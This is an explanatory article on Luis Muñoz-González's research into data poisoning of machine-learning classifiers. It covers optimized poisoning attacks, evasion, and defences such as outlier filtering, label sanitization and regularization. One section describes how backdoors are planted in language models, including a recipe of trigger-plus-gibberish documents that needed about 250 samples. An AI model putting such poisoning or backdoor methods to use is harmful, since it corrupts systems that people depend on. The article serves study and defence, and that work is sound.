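# Luis Muñoz-González on data poisoning attacks and robust federated learning

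## Who is Luis Muñoz-González, and what is data poisoning?

Luis Muñoz-González is a researcher in machine learning security. He is best known for his work at Imperial College London on data poisoning, an attack that inserts or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. He and his co-authors have shown how an attacker can compute damaging training data, and how a defender can filter it out or limit the harm. They have also proposed Adaptive Federated Averaging, a method for training one model across many parties when some of them are malicious.

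He came to the subject from statistics. His doctoral thesis at University Carlos III of Madrid, *Gaussian processes methods for nostationary regression* (2014), was about models that predict a quantity and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. The standard version assumes that the noise in the data is equally strong everywhere. He and his supervisors, Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and Aníbal Figueiras-Vidal, argued in *Divisive gaussian processes for nonstationary regression* (2014) that this assumption can be unrealistic for many real problems.

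By October 2015 Muñoz-González was at Imperial, in the Resilient Information Systems Security group led by Emil Lupu, who co-authored his main papers on poisoning and other attacks. In April 2023 Javier Carnerero-Cano, a doctoral student in the group, named Muñoz-González and Lupu as his supervisors. Two months later, *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2023) still listed Muñoz-González at Imperial. The computer science bibliography dblp lists Telefónica Research in Spain ahead of Imperial in his entry but gives no dates, so he may since have moved to industry.

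### How a classifier learns

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam and legitimate mail, or pictures of handwritten digits into the ten digits. A learning algorithm takes training data, which are examples each labeled with the correct class, and adjusts the classifier's parameters (its internal numbers) until the classifier does well on those examples.

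Developers usually measure a classifier's performance with a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. One example is the log-loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. For a spam email, the log-loss is about 0.1 if the classifier puts the chance of spam at 90%, and about 2.3 if it puts the chance at 10%. Training searches for the parameters w that make the loss L over the training data D as small as possible, or in symbols w* = arg min L(D, w). The developer then measures the error on test data, which are examples not used in training.

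The theory behind this procedure assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the same source as the inputs the classifier will receive in use. Poisoning breaks that assumption because some of the examples come from an attacker who wants the classifier to fail. The algorithm minimizes the loss on these examples along with the rest. Each example the attacker adds or alters is called a poisoning point.

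### Where the bad data gets in

In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017), Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues illustrate the danger with PDFRate, an online tool that examined PDF files for malware. After each verdict, PDFRate let the user confirm or reject the result, so a malicious user could keep sending wrong feedback and gradually degrade the system's performance. The scenario is hypothetical, but it would require no break-in because PDFRate let strangers help label its data.

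The authors see a more general problem behind the example: large collections of data rarely come with reliable labels. Malware researchers gather samples from honeypots, which are deliberately vulnerable machines, and from services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are common. An attacker's false labels would be mixed in with many honest mistakes. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues add that an attacker might also take over data sources such as sensors and other connected devices.

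Poisoning corrupts a model's training data, whereas evasion alters the input to an already trained model. For example, a criminal can evade a detector by rewriting a malicious PDF until the detector accepts it, or poison the detector by corrupting the feedback used to retrain it, so that next month's version accepts the original file. An attacker can also combine the two, since poisoning can make later evasion easier.

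### What the attacker wants

An indiscriminate attack is meant to raise the model's errors on any input. Against a spam filter, this amounts to a denial of service, because people switch off a filter that loses enough legitimate mail. Most of the literature uses the term "targeted attacks" for those meant to cause errors only on chosen inputs, such as one company's mail. These are harder to notice because the rest of the system works normally.

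Earlier poisoning research had dealt only with two-class problems, where a classifier can mislabel an example in only one way. A classifier that sorts images into ten digits can mislabel each image in nine ways. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues therefore distinguished attacks meant to cause any error from attacks meant to cause a particular one. In a 2018 lecture, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Muñoz-González gave the example of an attack that makes a classifier label the digit 8 as a 3.

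A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small mark in the corner of a picture. The model performs normally on other inputs, so ordinary test data will not expose the backdoor. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues list backdoors among the possible results of poisoning, but their own experiments concern indiscriminate attacks, which aim to raise errors everywhere. Their results may not apply to backdoors, because the poisoning points in an indiscriminate attack have to counteract the honest data, while a backdoor only requires the model to learn one extra association, which the honest data may never contradict.

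### What the attacker knows

The damage an attacker can do depends on what the attacker knows. The 2017 paper divides this knowledge into four parts: the training data, the features (measured properties the model uses, such as word counts in an email), the learning algorithm and its loss function, and the trained parameters. An attacker with perfect knowledge knows all four.

Limited knowledge means anything less than that, and the paper focuses on two cases. In the first, the attacker knows the features and the algorithm but not the training data, and collects substitute data from similar sources. In the second, the data are public but the algorithm is secret or too hard to attack directly, so the attacker prepares poisoning points against a substitute model, hoping they will also harm the real one. Researchers call the extent to which such points harm the real model transferability.

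Attackers also vary in how much control they have over the data. An attacker often cannot choose the labels, because somebody else assigns them. Feedback on a service like PDFRate is an exception. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues likewise let their attacker choose any features and any label, as long as the result is a valid data point.

Most of the poisoning research that follows assumes an attacker with perfect knowledge, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues concede is unrealistic in most cases. Their paper and the 2017 paper defend the assumption on the same ground. An attacker who knows less should do no better than one who knows everything, so the assumption gives defenders an upper bound on the damage. It also means they don't have to rely on secrecy, which may not last.

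The bound can be wrong in either direction, though. Researchers find their "optimal" attacks by following gradients, a step-by-step search that can stop at a good solution and miss the best one, so the real worst case may be worse than the measured one. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found the opposite error in earlier studies, which were too pessimistic because they held the defender's settings fixed, when a sensible defender would readjust them as the data changed.

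### Attack graphs and evasion

Muñoz-González's work at Imperial began with attacks on computer networks. An attack graph maps the routes a hacker could take through a network by exploiting one vulnerability after another. *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2015) turns such a map into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities, and computes the chance that an intruder reaches each node. If either of two exploits, with success probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, is enough to compromise a machine, its risk is 1 − (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.91; if the intruder needs both, it is 0.09. When an alarm shows that a node has been compromised, the administrator sets its probability to 1 and recomputes the others. A table of every possible combination for 40 nodes would fill 8,192 gigabytes, so the paper uses the junction tree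 algorithm, which groups nodes into clusters and passes partial results between them. This works for graphs of hundreds of nodes. For larger graphs, *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (Muñoz-González, Sgandurra and colleagues, 2016) uses loopy belief propagation, an approximate method that takes time in proportion to the number of nodes and handles 3,000 of them in about 60 seconds on a laptop. Its typical error was mostly below 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 when tested on 40-node graphs, which are small enough to compare with exact answers. Nearly all the graphs are synthetic, because no public collection of real ones existed, and the exploit probabilities come from standard severity scores that the researchers regard as rough estimates.

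The other strand is evasion, which he studied with Kenneth Co. Many evasion attacks compute a separate alteration for each input. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single faint pattern that causes errors on a large share of the images an attacker adds it to, and the Imperial College London group considers such patterns more dangerous because they are easy to apply at scale. Earlier methods for making them needed access to the model's internals. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), which Muñoz-González wrote with Co, de Maupeou and Lupu, instead uses ready-made patterns from computer graphics, where artists use them to generate natural-looking textures. Only four numbers control each pattern. Single patterns fooled a model on up to 90% of the dataset, though that figure includes images the model gets wrong anyway. Inception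 v3, a widely used image classifier, misclassified 22% of untouched photographs, 27% with random speckle added, and 58% with a typical pattern from the more effective of the two types tested. The team could also tune a pattern to a particular image with fewer than ten queries to the model on average, using a search procedure based on Gaussian processes, the subject of Muñoz-González's thesis. They limited how far each pixel could change, but acknowledge that this is an imperfect guide to what people notice, because coarse patterns stand out more than fine ones under the same limit.

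### The 2018 lectures

On 20 December 2018 Muñoz-González gave two lectures in Madrid, first on poisoning and then on evasion. He told the audience that machine learning systems are "one of the weakest parts in the security chain". The 2017 paper was more cautious, saying that machine learning can be the weakest link. Both statements are judgements, since nobody had measured how classifiers compare with stolen passwords or unpatched servers as security weaknesses. He could cite a series of experiments in which attacks on spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers had worked.

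The second lecture, *Adversarial Machine Learning (Part 2)* (2018), ended with existing defences, which sometimes failed when attackers targeted them directly. His example was adversarial training, which adds manipulated inputs to the training data to teach the model to resist them. It helps against the kinds of manipulation that the developer thought to include, but the noise patterns from computer graphics were a different kind.

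He then asked how to test the security of a machine learning system, and called for new design and testing methods that include worst-case analysis. The usual test measures average error on examples that nobody chose to cause harm, so a good result shows little about how the system will behave when an attacker has carefully selected its inputs or training data. Security testers have to search for these worst cases themselves. For poisoning, this means finding the training points that would do the most harm, when each candidate point changes the trained model.

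## How can an attacker compute the most damaging training data?

To find out how much harm a poisoning point does, an attacker has to train the model on it and measure the result. Trying points at random would take too many training runs, since even a small picture of a digit has 784 pixels to adjust. Researchers instead treat the search as a bilevel optimization problem, an optimization problem that contains another one.

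Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoning points, and V the validation data, a separate set of clean examples on which the attacker measures the damage. The attacker solves

max over P of L(V, w*)

where w* is the learner's answer to a problem of its own:

w* = arg min over w of L(D ∪ P, w)

The learner trains as usual on the clean and poisoned data together, which gives the parameters w*. The attacker chooses the poisoned points P so that w* performs as badly as possible on clean data. P affects that performance only through w*, so the attacker has to work out how each change to P will change w*.

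This framing is older than the 2017 paper. In 2012, Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov used it to attack support vector machines, classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. In 2015, Huang Xiao, Biggio and others did the same to three standard methods for fitting linear models. That year, Shike Mei and Xiaojin Zhu gave a general treatment for convex problems, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. Biggio later co-authored the 2017 paper with Ambra Demontis and Fabio Roli of the University of Cagliari, and Andrea Paudice, Vasin Wongrassamee and Lupu of Imperial.

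Muñoz-González and colleagues fitted their multiclass attacks into the same framework. To cause mistakes of any kind (an error-generic attack), the attacker maximizes the loss on the correct labels, as in the formula above. To cause particular mistakes (an error-specific attack), the attacker relabels the validation examples with the desired mistakes and then minimizes the loss on those false labels. They also added a way to solve the problem with less computation, called back-gradient optimization.

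### Tracing training backwards

The attacker creates a poisoning point by copying a training example and giving it a wrong label, which stays fixed. The attacker then computes which small change to the point's features would raise the validation loss fastest, makes that change, retrains the model, and repeats until the loss stops rising. The direction of the change is hard to compute because, by the chain rule, it depends on how the trained parameters respond to the poisoning point. The other term in the chain rule, how the validation loss responds to the trained parameters, is easy to compute.

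The older method computes the second quantity from the end state of training, where the training loss is at a minimum and its gradient (its slope with respect to each parameter) is zero. If the poisoning point moves slightly, the parameters have to shift until the gradient is zero again, which gives a system of linear equations for the shift. Solving it directly means inverting a p × p table of second derivatives, where p is the number of parameters, so the time grows as p³ and the memory as p². For logistic regression on images of digits, a simple model with 7,850 parameters, the table has about 62 million entries. For a network with 450,000 parameters, it has about 200 billion, or about 800 gigabytes.

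Muñoz-González and colleagues acknowledge that a technique called conjugate gradients can solve the equations without writing out the table. They still objected that the method assumes a gradient of exactly zero, so the attacker must train the model to high precision before every change to the point. Developers usually stop training a neural network well before it reaches that precision.

Back-gradient optimization follows the steps of training instead. Justin Domke developed the idea in 2012, and Dougal Maclaurin, David Duvenaud and Ryan Adams extended it in 2015 to tune hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The attacker runs T training steps, then works backwards through T steps from the final parameters, adding up how much the poisoning point contributed at each step. The attacker doesn't have to invert a table or train the model until it converges.

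Suppose a model consists of one number, w, which starts at zero and learns the mean of ten numbers by gradient descent with a step size of 0.5. Each step moves w halfway to the mean. In a fully trained model, raising one of the ten numbers by 1 raises w by 0.1. If training stops after three steps, we can find the effect by tracing back from the last step. That step contributes half of 0.1, or 0.05. The middle step also contributed 0.05, but the last step halved that to 0.025. The first step's contribution was halved twice, to 0.0125. The total is 0.0875, or (1/10)(1 − 0.5³). This is the exact effect on the partly trained model, and it is 12.5% less than the effect on a fully trained one. After ten steps, the difference is only 0.1%.

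Working backwards requires the parameters at every earlier step. Storing them all would take too much memory for a large network, so the method recomputes them by undoing the training steps one at a time. The printed algorithm does this only approximately, because it adds back the gradient at the current parameters, whereas training subtracted the gradient at the earlier ones. If the mean in the example is 8, w goes from 0 to 4, 6 and 7, and undoing the last step by the printed rule gives 6.5 instead of 6. This error does no harm in the example, because the second derivatives are the same everywhere. In a neural network they vary, so errors in the recomputed parameters also distort the computed direction. Smaller training steps reduce these errors.

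### Spam, ransomware and handwritten digits

The first experiments used two security datasets. Spambase has 4,601 emails, described by the presence or absence of 54 words. The other dataset, from an earlier study by Sgandurra, Muñoz-González and others, has 530 samples of ransomware and 549 harmless programs, described by 400 features of their behaviour. The researchers split each dataset at random ten times, using 100 examples for training, 400 for validation and the rest for testing, and averaged the results. They attacked two linear classifiers, which add up weighted features, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons.

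An attacker with perfect knowledge added up to 20 poisoning points. On Spambase, poisoning about 15% of the training data raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the neural network's to 25%. On the ransomware data, the neural network was about as vulnerable as the linear classifiers.

The next target was logistic regression trained on 1,000 images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data nearly doubled the error across all ten digits, while random label flipping did much less damage. In the error-specific version, the attacker tried to make the model classify 8s as 3s. With less than 4% of the data poisoned, the error rate on 8s rose from about 20% to 50%, while the errors on 3s rose only slightly.

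These effects are large, but the training sets were tiny. With 100 examples, a single poisoning point makes up about 1% of the data. The results also assume that the defender doesn't remove outliers, which poisoning points often are, or readjust the regularization (a penalty on large parameters) as the data change.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also tested whether poisoning points made for one model harm others. Earlier work had shown that evasion attacks transfer between models, but they knew of no such test for poisoning. Points made for one linear classifier did almost the same damage to the other, and less but still noticeable damage to the small neural network. Points made for the network did much less harm to the linear classifiers. Demontis later led a broader study of transferability, published in 2019. Cina, Grosse and colleagues (2024) cite that study in *Machine Learning Security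 against Data Poisoning* as evidence that points prepared on substitute data can also work.

### The test on a deep network

Only one experiment in the 2017 paper attacked a deep network, although the paper's title refers to deep learning. The target was a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters. Such networks detect small visual patterns and combine them over several layers. To keep the test simple, the authors used only the digits 1, 5 and 6. They added ten poisoning points to 1,000 training images and repeated the experiment on five splits of the data.

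The deep network's error rose only slightly, and the increase was not significant. Under the same conditions, ten poisoning points raised the error of logistic regression from 2% to 4.3%, compared with 2.1% for random label flipping. The attacks also failed to transfer between the two models. Points made for logistic regression had no effect on the deep network, and points made for the network harmed logistic regression about as much as random label flips did.

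The experiment did show that the computation was possible. Earlier in 2017, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had made poisoning points for a deep network, but they froze all of it except the last layer, which reduced the problem to attacking logistic regression. Muñoz-González and colleagues computed their points through every layer. They called the result a proof of concept and said their main limitation was the lack of extensive tests on deep networks. They also concluded that an attacker who controls a small fraction of the data can significantly compromise neural networks, based on the network with ten hidden neurons, trained on 100 examples.

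This experiment doesn't make clear why the deep network held up. Ten points may have been too few, the network may be more resilient, as the authors tentatively suggest, or the search may have failed to find damaging points. The altered digits for the deep network looked identical to the originals, while those for logistic regression had visible changes. The authors compare this to evasion attacks, where invisible changes can fool a deep network, but the lack of visible change would also fit a search that had barely moved from its starting point.

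### Later attacks on deep networks

In *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022) reran the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST dataset, with poisoning points equal to 3% of the training data, and compared it with their own attack.

| Target model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy lost to back-gradient attack | Time | Accuracy lost to newer attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
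| Logistic regression | 92.35% | 2.53 points | 27 hours | 2.79 points | 1.1 hours |
| Three-layer neural network | 98.04% | 0.37 points | 239 hours | 1.50 points | 15 hours |
| Convolutional network | 99.13% | 0.09 points | 2,153 hours | 1.11 points | 75 hours |

The 2017 method took about 90 days of computing to lower the convolutional network's accuracy by less than a tenth of a point. Much of that time is due to making the poisoning points one at a time. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) had also pointed out this drawback. Lu and colleagues instead train a second neural network that generates all the points together, so making more points takes no longer.

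Their attack also uses the older formula, with its table of second derivatives, and avoids inverting the table by using conjugate gradients. The 2017 paper had rejected this approach as impractical for neural networks because it needs precise convergence. The newer attack works with only 20 training steps for each update of the attacker, so convergence seems not to need to be as precise as the 2017 paper claimed.

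The newer attack did more damage on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With 3% poisoning, it cut the accuracy of ResNet-18, a deeper network, from 94.95% to 89.41%. The back-gradient attack was too computationally demanding to run on this dataset. The loss from the newer attack matters, but it is far from a denial of service, and Lu and colleagues say they would ideally like the damage to be much larger than the share of poisoned data. Crude label flipping lowered the accuracy of the convolutional network for MNIST by only 0.07 points, even when they added as many mislabelled images as there were clean ones.

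They also varied the size of the training set, drawn from a two-digit version of MNIST, while keeping the share of poison at 3%. The back-gradient attack became weaker as the set grew. The percentages in the 2017 paper, which come from 100 or 1,000 training examples, are therefore a poor guide to how the same share of poison would affect a large dataset.

The newer attack also transferred differently between models. Poisoning examples it made for the convolutional network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 3.22 percentage points, more than examples made for logistic regression itself did. Examples made for logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points. In 2017, the examples made for neural networks were the ones that transferred badly, so transferability seems to depend on the attack as well as on the pair of models.

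The 2017 paper has been more influential for its method than for demonstrating harm to deep networks. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey, credits it with pioneering the use of hyperparameter optimization techniques for poisoning. Biggio, Demontis and Roli co-wrote both papers, so the survey's assessment is not independent. But Lu and colleagues, who have no such connection, treat the back-gradient attack as one of the few baselines for neural networks. Both the survey and Lu and colleagues link the attack to MetaPoison, a 2020 attack that uses a related technique to make deep networks misclassify one chosen image.

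*Wild Patterns Reloaded* still describes practical indiscriminate attacks on deep networks as an open problem. Some attacks had seriously damaged such networks, but they required the attacker to alter a large part of the training set. In 2024 Cina and colleagues again listed the difficulty of scaling up optimized attacks among the main challenges.

### Backdoors in language models

Planting a backdoor takes far less poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many poisoned documents it takes to plant one in a language model. The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger and write normally otherwise. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained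 up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random word fragments.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data. When the researchers poisoned fine-tuning, the later stage of training that turns a model into an assistant, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data.

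These attackers wrote their documents to a simple recipe, without solving a bilevel problem, computing a gradient or knowing the model's parameters. The result does not contradict the weak effect on the convolutional network in 2017, because that experiment measured error on ordinary inputs. Souly's attack would barely have changed that error, since the models still produced normal text when the trigger was absent.

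*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares backdoors with label flipping on small classifiers. On MNIST, planting a backdoor changed clean accuracy by at most 1.15 percentage points across all the models and poisoning rates in the study, and the trigger worked nearly every time. Label flipping, by contrast, visibly lowered ordinary performance.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a mathematical explanation based on a single artificial neuron. They calculate how strong a trigger must be when the attacker controls only a small share of the data. If the model's internal features stay fixed during training, cutting that share by a factor of 100 means the trigger must be ten times stronger. If the model learns its own features, as modern networks do, the trigger only needs to be about three times stronger.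 In both cases, the change in clean accuracy is proportional to the square of the poisoned share, so it is tiny when the share is small. A single neuron is much simpler than a language model, but they found the same advantage for the attacker in networks trained on three image datasets.

For language models, the closest question to the one Muñoz-González and his co-authors asked is how much poisoning lowers overall quality. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on clean data. The relative increase roughly followed C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are fitted constants. Standard smooth models of training predict that a is 2, so halving the poison would quarter the damage. The measured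 exponent was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training length. The researchers had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they were looking for general damage.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes hidden backdoors planted in AI agents during fine-tuning. It also reports that the attack depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data, but the attack needed more examples than the 250 documents in Souly's experiment.

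It is less clear how long the effects last. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), by contrast, a backdoor planted at the start survived all the later stages of training, and the model's scores on standard benchmarks did not fall. An attacker can also try to shift a model's general preferences without using a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this with poisoned text of the kind found in public online discussions. Very small amounts changed the models' preferences, but fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models than in smaller ones.

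## Can poisoned data be removed, or its effect limited?

The attacks that Muñoz-González and his co-authors computed in 2017 assume the defender trains on all the data received without checking them. In 2018 the Imperial group found that simple filtering before training prevents most of the harm from such attacks, because the most damaging points tend to look unusual.

### Filtering out strange examples

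A linear classifier adds up weighted features, so an example with extreme feature values can strongly influence the model. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a two-feature problem in which the attacker could place one point anywhere inside a square. The attacker's objective was to raise the validation error, with no penalty for differing from the genuine data, and the search moved the point away from that data until it reached the edge of the square.

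Paudice and Muñoz-González developed the filter with András György and Lupu. It relies on trusted data, a small set of examples that the defender knows to be clean. The defender splits this set by class and builds an outlier detector for each one. In one version, the detector picks 20 trusted examples at random and scores a new example by its distance to the nearest of them. The defender then sets a threshold, such as the 99th percentile of the trusted examples' own scores. If the threshold for spam is 4, the defender discards a new email labelled as spam that scores 6.

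The researchers tested the filter on the spam dataset and on MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, adding poisoning points equal to 20% of the training set. On the spam data, the attack raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and filtering brought it back to 11.6%. On MNIST, the error rose from 3.7% to 39.1%, and filtering cut it to 7.0%, nearly twice the clean error. Of the detectors compared, the one that estimates how densely the data cluster around each point did best on the spam data but worst on MNIST, probably because density is hard to estimate with 784 features.

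The trusted sets in these experiments, 200 emails and 800 digits, were as large as the training sets. A defender with that many clean, labelled examples could train on them instead. The filter would be more useful to a defender with a few hundred trusted examples and a large amount of new data, but the experiments didn't test that case.

Paudice and colleagues also tried label flipping, where the attacker changes only the labels. On the spam data without a filter, random flips did slightly less harm than the optimized attack, giving an error of 18.0% compared with 19.5%. With the filter, they did more harm, giving an error of 14.9% compared with 11.6%. Mislabelled emails are harder to filter out because they are still genuine emails with ordinary features, and they often lie close to the class they are labelled as. The researchers concluded that attackers face a trade-off between damage and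 detectability, and that security tests should include it.

Attackers can also design optimized points to get past the filter. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, confirmed that many existing attacks fail against a defender who filters, and built three that evade several common kinds of detector, including ones based on nearest neighbours. With 3% poisoned data, these attacks raised the error on a set of Enron emails from 3% to 24%, and on film reviews from 12% to 29%.

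*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) traces such failures to the assumption that poison lies far from clean data, and notes that attackers can break some filters by placing poisoned points near one another. A detector that looks for isolated points will miss a cluster. The 2018 filter is less vulnerable to clustering because it measures distance only to trusted examples, but it can still miss poison close to them.

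### Correcting suspicious labels

The Imperial group's next defence targeted label flipping. *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2018) tests it against a stronger attack than random flips. Finding the best set of labels to flip would mean trying every combination, so the attack is greedy. It flips each label on its own, retrains the classifier each time, keeps the most damaging flip, and repeats with the remaining labels. Choosing 20 flips among 100 training examples this way takes 1,810 training runs.

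The defence finds the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share of neighbours with the most common label is at least a threshold η, between 0.5 and 1, the example gets that label. Otherwise it keeps its own.

Suppose k is 5, η is 0.8, and an email is labelled legitimate. If four of its five nearest neighbours are spam, the share is 0.8 and the defender relabels the email as spam. If only three are spam, the share is 0.6 and the label stays. In their main experiments, the researchers set η to 0.5. With two classes, the most common label always reaches that threshold, so every example takes the majority label of its neighbours.

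They tested the defence on three two-class tasks (breast cancer diagnosis, the digits 1 and 7, and spam), with 100 training examples each. Flipping 20% of the labels multiplied the error by 2.8, 6.0 and 4.5 respectively. With relabelling, the error stayed close to its clean level on the cancer and spam data and was very slightly higher on the digits. When there was no attack, relabelling slightly reduced accuracy because it also changes some correct labels where the classes overlap.

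This defence also relied on trusted data, though less directly, because the researchers used 100 clean examples to choose k. Larger values of k worked better under heavy poisoning and slightly worse under light poisoning. Paudice and colleagues expected aggressive label flips to land deep inside the wrong class, where unpoisoned neighbours would outnumber them. They left the harder cases of attackers who try to avoid detection and coordinated poisoning points to future work.

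### Poison that resembles genuine data

A year later, members of the same group built an attack designed to get past their own filter. Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, started from a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks trained against each other. One network, the generator, produces fake examples, and the other, the discriminator, tries to tell them from genuine ones. Their version, pGAN, adds the classifier under attack as a third player:

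min over G, max over D and C of α V(D, G) + (1 − α) W(C, G)

Here G is the generator, D the discriminator and C the classifier. V measures how well the discriminator separates fake examples from genuine ones. W is the negative of the classifier's loss on a mixture of genuine and poisoned training data. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase V and the classifier to increase W, while it adjusts the generator to decrease both. To decrease both, the generator has to produce examples that look genuine and are hard for the classifier to fit.

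The weight α balances how realistic the poisoned examples are against how much they damage the classifier. At α = 1 the classifier has no influence, and pGAN becomes an ordinary generator of realistic examples. At α = 0 the generator is trained only to cause damage, regardless of realism. At α = 0.1 damage has nine times the weight of realism. In a test with two features, low but nonzero values of α moved the poisoned points towards the region where the two classes overlap, so most of them did not stand out as outliers.

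This takes less computation than the bilevel attack because the generator uses the classifier's loss on the poisoning points, rather than on clean data, as a proxy for the damage. Once trained, it can produce as many points as the attacker wants. The researchers did not compare the two attacks directly, because the 2017 method would have taken too long on networks and datasets of this size.

They tested pGAN on two pairs of similar classes: the digits 3 and 5 from MNIST, and sneakers and ankle boots from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing images. The defender had 500 trusted examples per class and used the 2018 filter, this time scoring each image by its distance to the fifth-nearest of 20 trusted images. With α = 0.1 and 40% of the training data poisoned, the error on the digits rose from 2.5% to more than 12%. The error on the shoes started at 4.75% and rose less. Many of the poisoned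 shoes looked like high-top sneakers or low-cut boots, which a person might also struggle to label.

On MNIST, whenever α was 0.1 or more, the filter discarded a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine data, so the training set ended up with a slightly higher proportion of poison than before. Real handwriting includes some odd digits, while the generator produced common shapes.

To be this stealthy, the attacker has to control 40% of the data, which is a very large share. More training data also helped the defender. With 20% poisoning, the gap between the clean and poisoned classifiers narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples. But an attack with a narrower goal needed much less poison. In a test with all ten digits, 4% poisoning raised the share of 3s that the classifier labelled as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly.

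Poisoning points placed close together can also defeat relabelling. If an attacker places six mislabelled emails near each other, each one's five nearest neighbours carry the same false label, so the rule doesn't correct them. It may also change the label of a correctly labelled email nearby. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2020), in *Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, state that relabelling can fail in this way. They cite the pGAN paper, but its main experiments tested the outlier filter, not relabelling, so those experiments don't show how often relabelling fails.

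In *How to Poison Data based on AI* (2019), a post for the International Data Spaces Association, Muñoz-González advised organisations that use shared data to apply outlier detection and label sanitization, with people checking a small part of the data by hand. He warned that in most cases these methods cannot detect coordinated or stealthy attacks. He also suggested rejecting data that make the system perform worse, though checking for this can take considerable resources, and tracking how far each contributor can be trusted. His other suggestions were larger datasets, combinations of several models, stable learning algorithms, and testing systems with deliberate attacks. Several of these measures limit the damage without requiring the defender to find the poisoned data.

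### Making the model less sensitive

Regularization, a penalty on large parameters, makes a learning algorithm more stable. Suppose a model learns the mean of some numbers, and the penalty is λ times the square of its one parameter, w. The best w is the mean divided by 1 + λ. With λ = 1, poisoned data that would have raised w by 2 raises it by 1. But the penalty also halves the value learned from clean data, so a penalty strong enough to protect the model under attack makes it less accurate when there is no attack.

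Earlier studies chose λ once and kept it fixed however much poison the attacker added. Huang Xiao and colleagues did so in 2015 and found regularized linear classifiers very vulnerable. The 2018 filter paper also used a fixed value on MNIST, and left the question of how λ should respond to poisoning for later. Carnerero-Cano took it up with Muñoz-González, Lupu and Phillippa Spencer of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, in a series of papers from 2020 to 2023. They let the defender choose λ again during the attack, using trusted data V:

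min over λ, max over P of L(V, w*)

where w* = arg min over w of L(D ∪ P, λ, w)

D, P and w* mean the same as in the earlier bilevel problem, but now the attacker changes P to raise the loss on the trusted data while the defender changes λ to lower it. In each round, the algorithm trains the model for a limited number of steps, works backwards through those steps to find how P and λ affect the loss, and adjusts both. This is a demanding test of the defence because the attacker knows the trusted data and how the defender uses them.

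In their main experiments, published in 2023, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues trained models to distinguish the digit 0 from 8, trousers from pullovers, and photographs of airplanes from photographs of frogs. Each task had 5,000 training examples. The defender had 500 trusted examples for each of the first two tasks and 1,000 for the photographs. The attacker replaced between 0 and 35% of the training data with poisoned examples. The attacks targeted logistic regression and neural networks with two hidden layers. The researchers averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

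Without regularization, the error rose sharply as the poison increased. For logistic regression, a λ chosen on clean data gave little protection. A large fixed λ limited the error under attack but made the model worse on clean data. When the defender relearned λ, the model did about as well as an unregularized one on clean data and came close to the model with the large fixed λ under heavy poisoning. Evaluations that used a fixed λ had therefore underestimated how much regularization can help.

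The learned regularization strength rose with the share of poison and then levelled off, so the penalty offset the attack only up to a point. Regularization helped the neural networks more than it helped logistic regression. For the neural networks, the researchers also learned a separate strength for each layer. These strengths rose faster in the later layers, which suggests that the attack affected those layers more. Under very heavy poisoning, the effect spread more evenly across the network.

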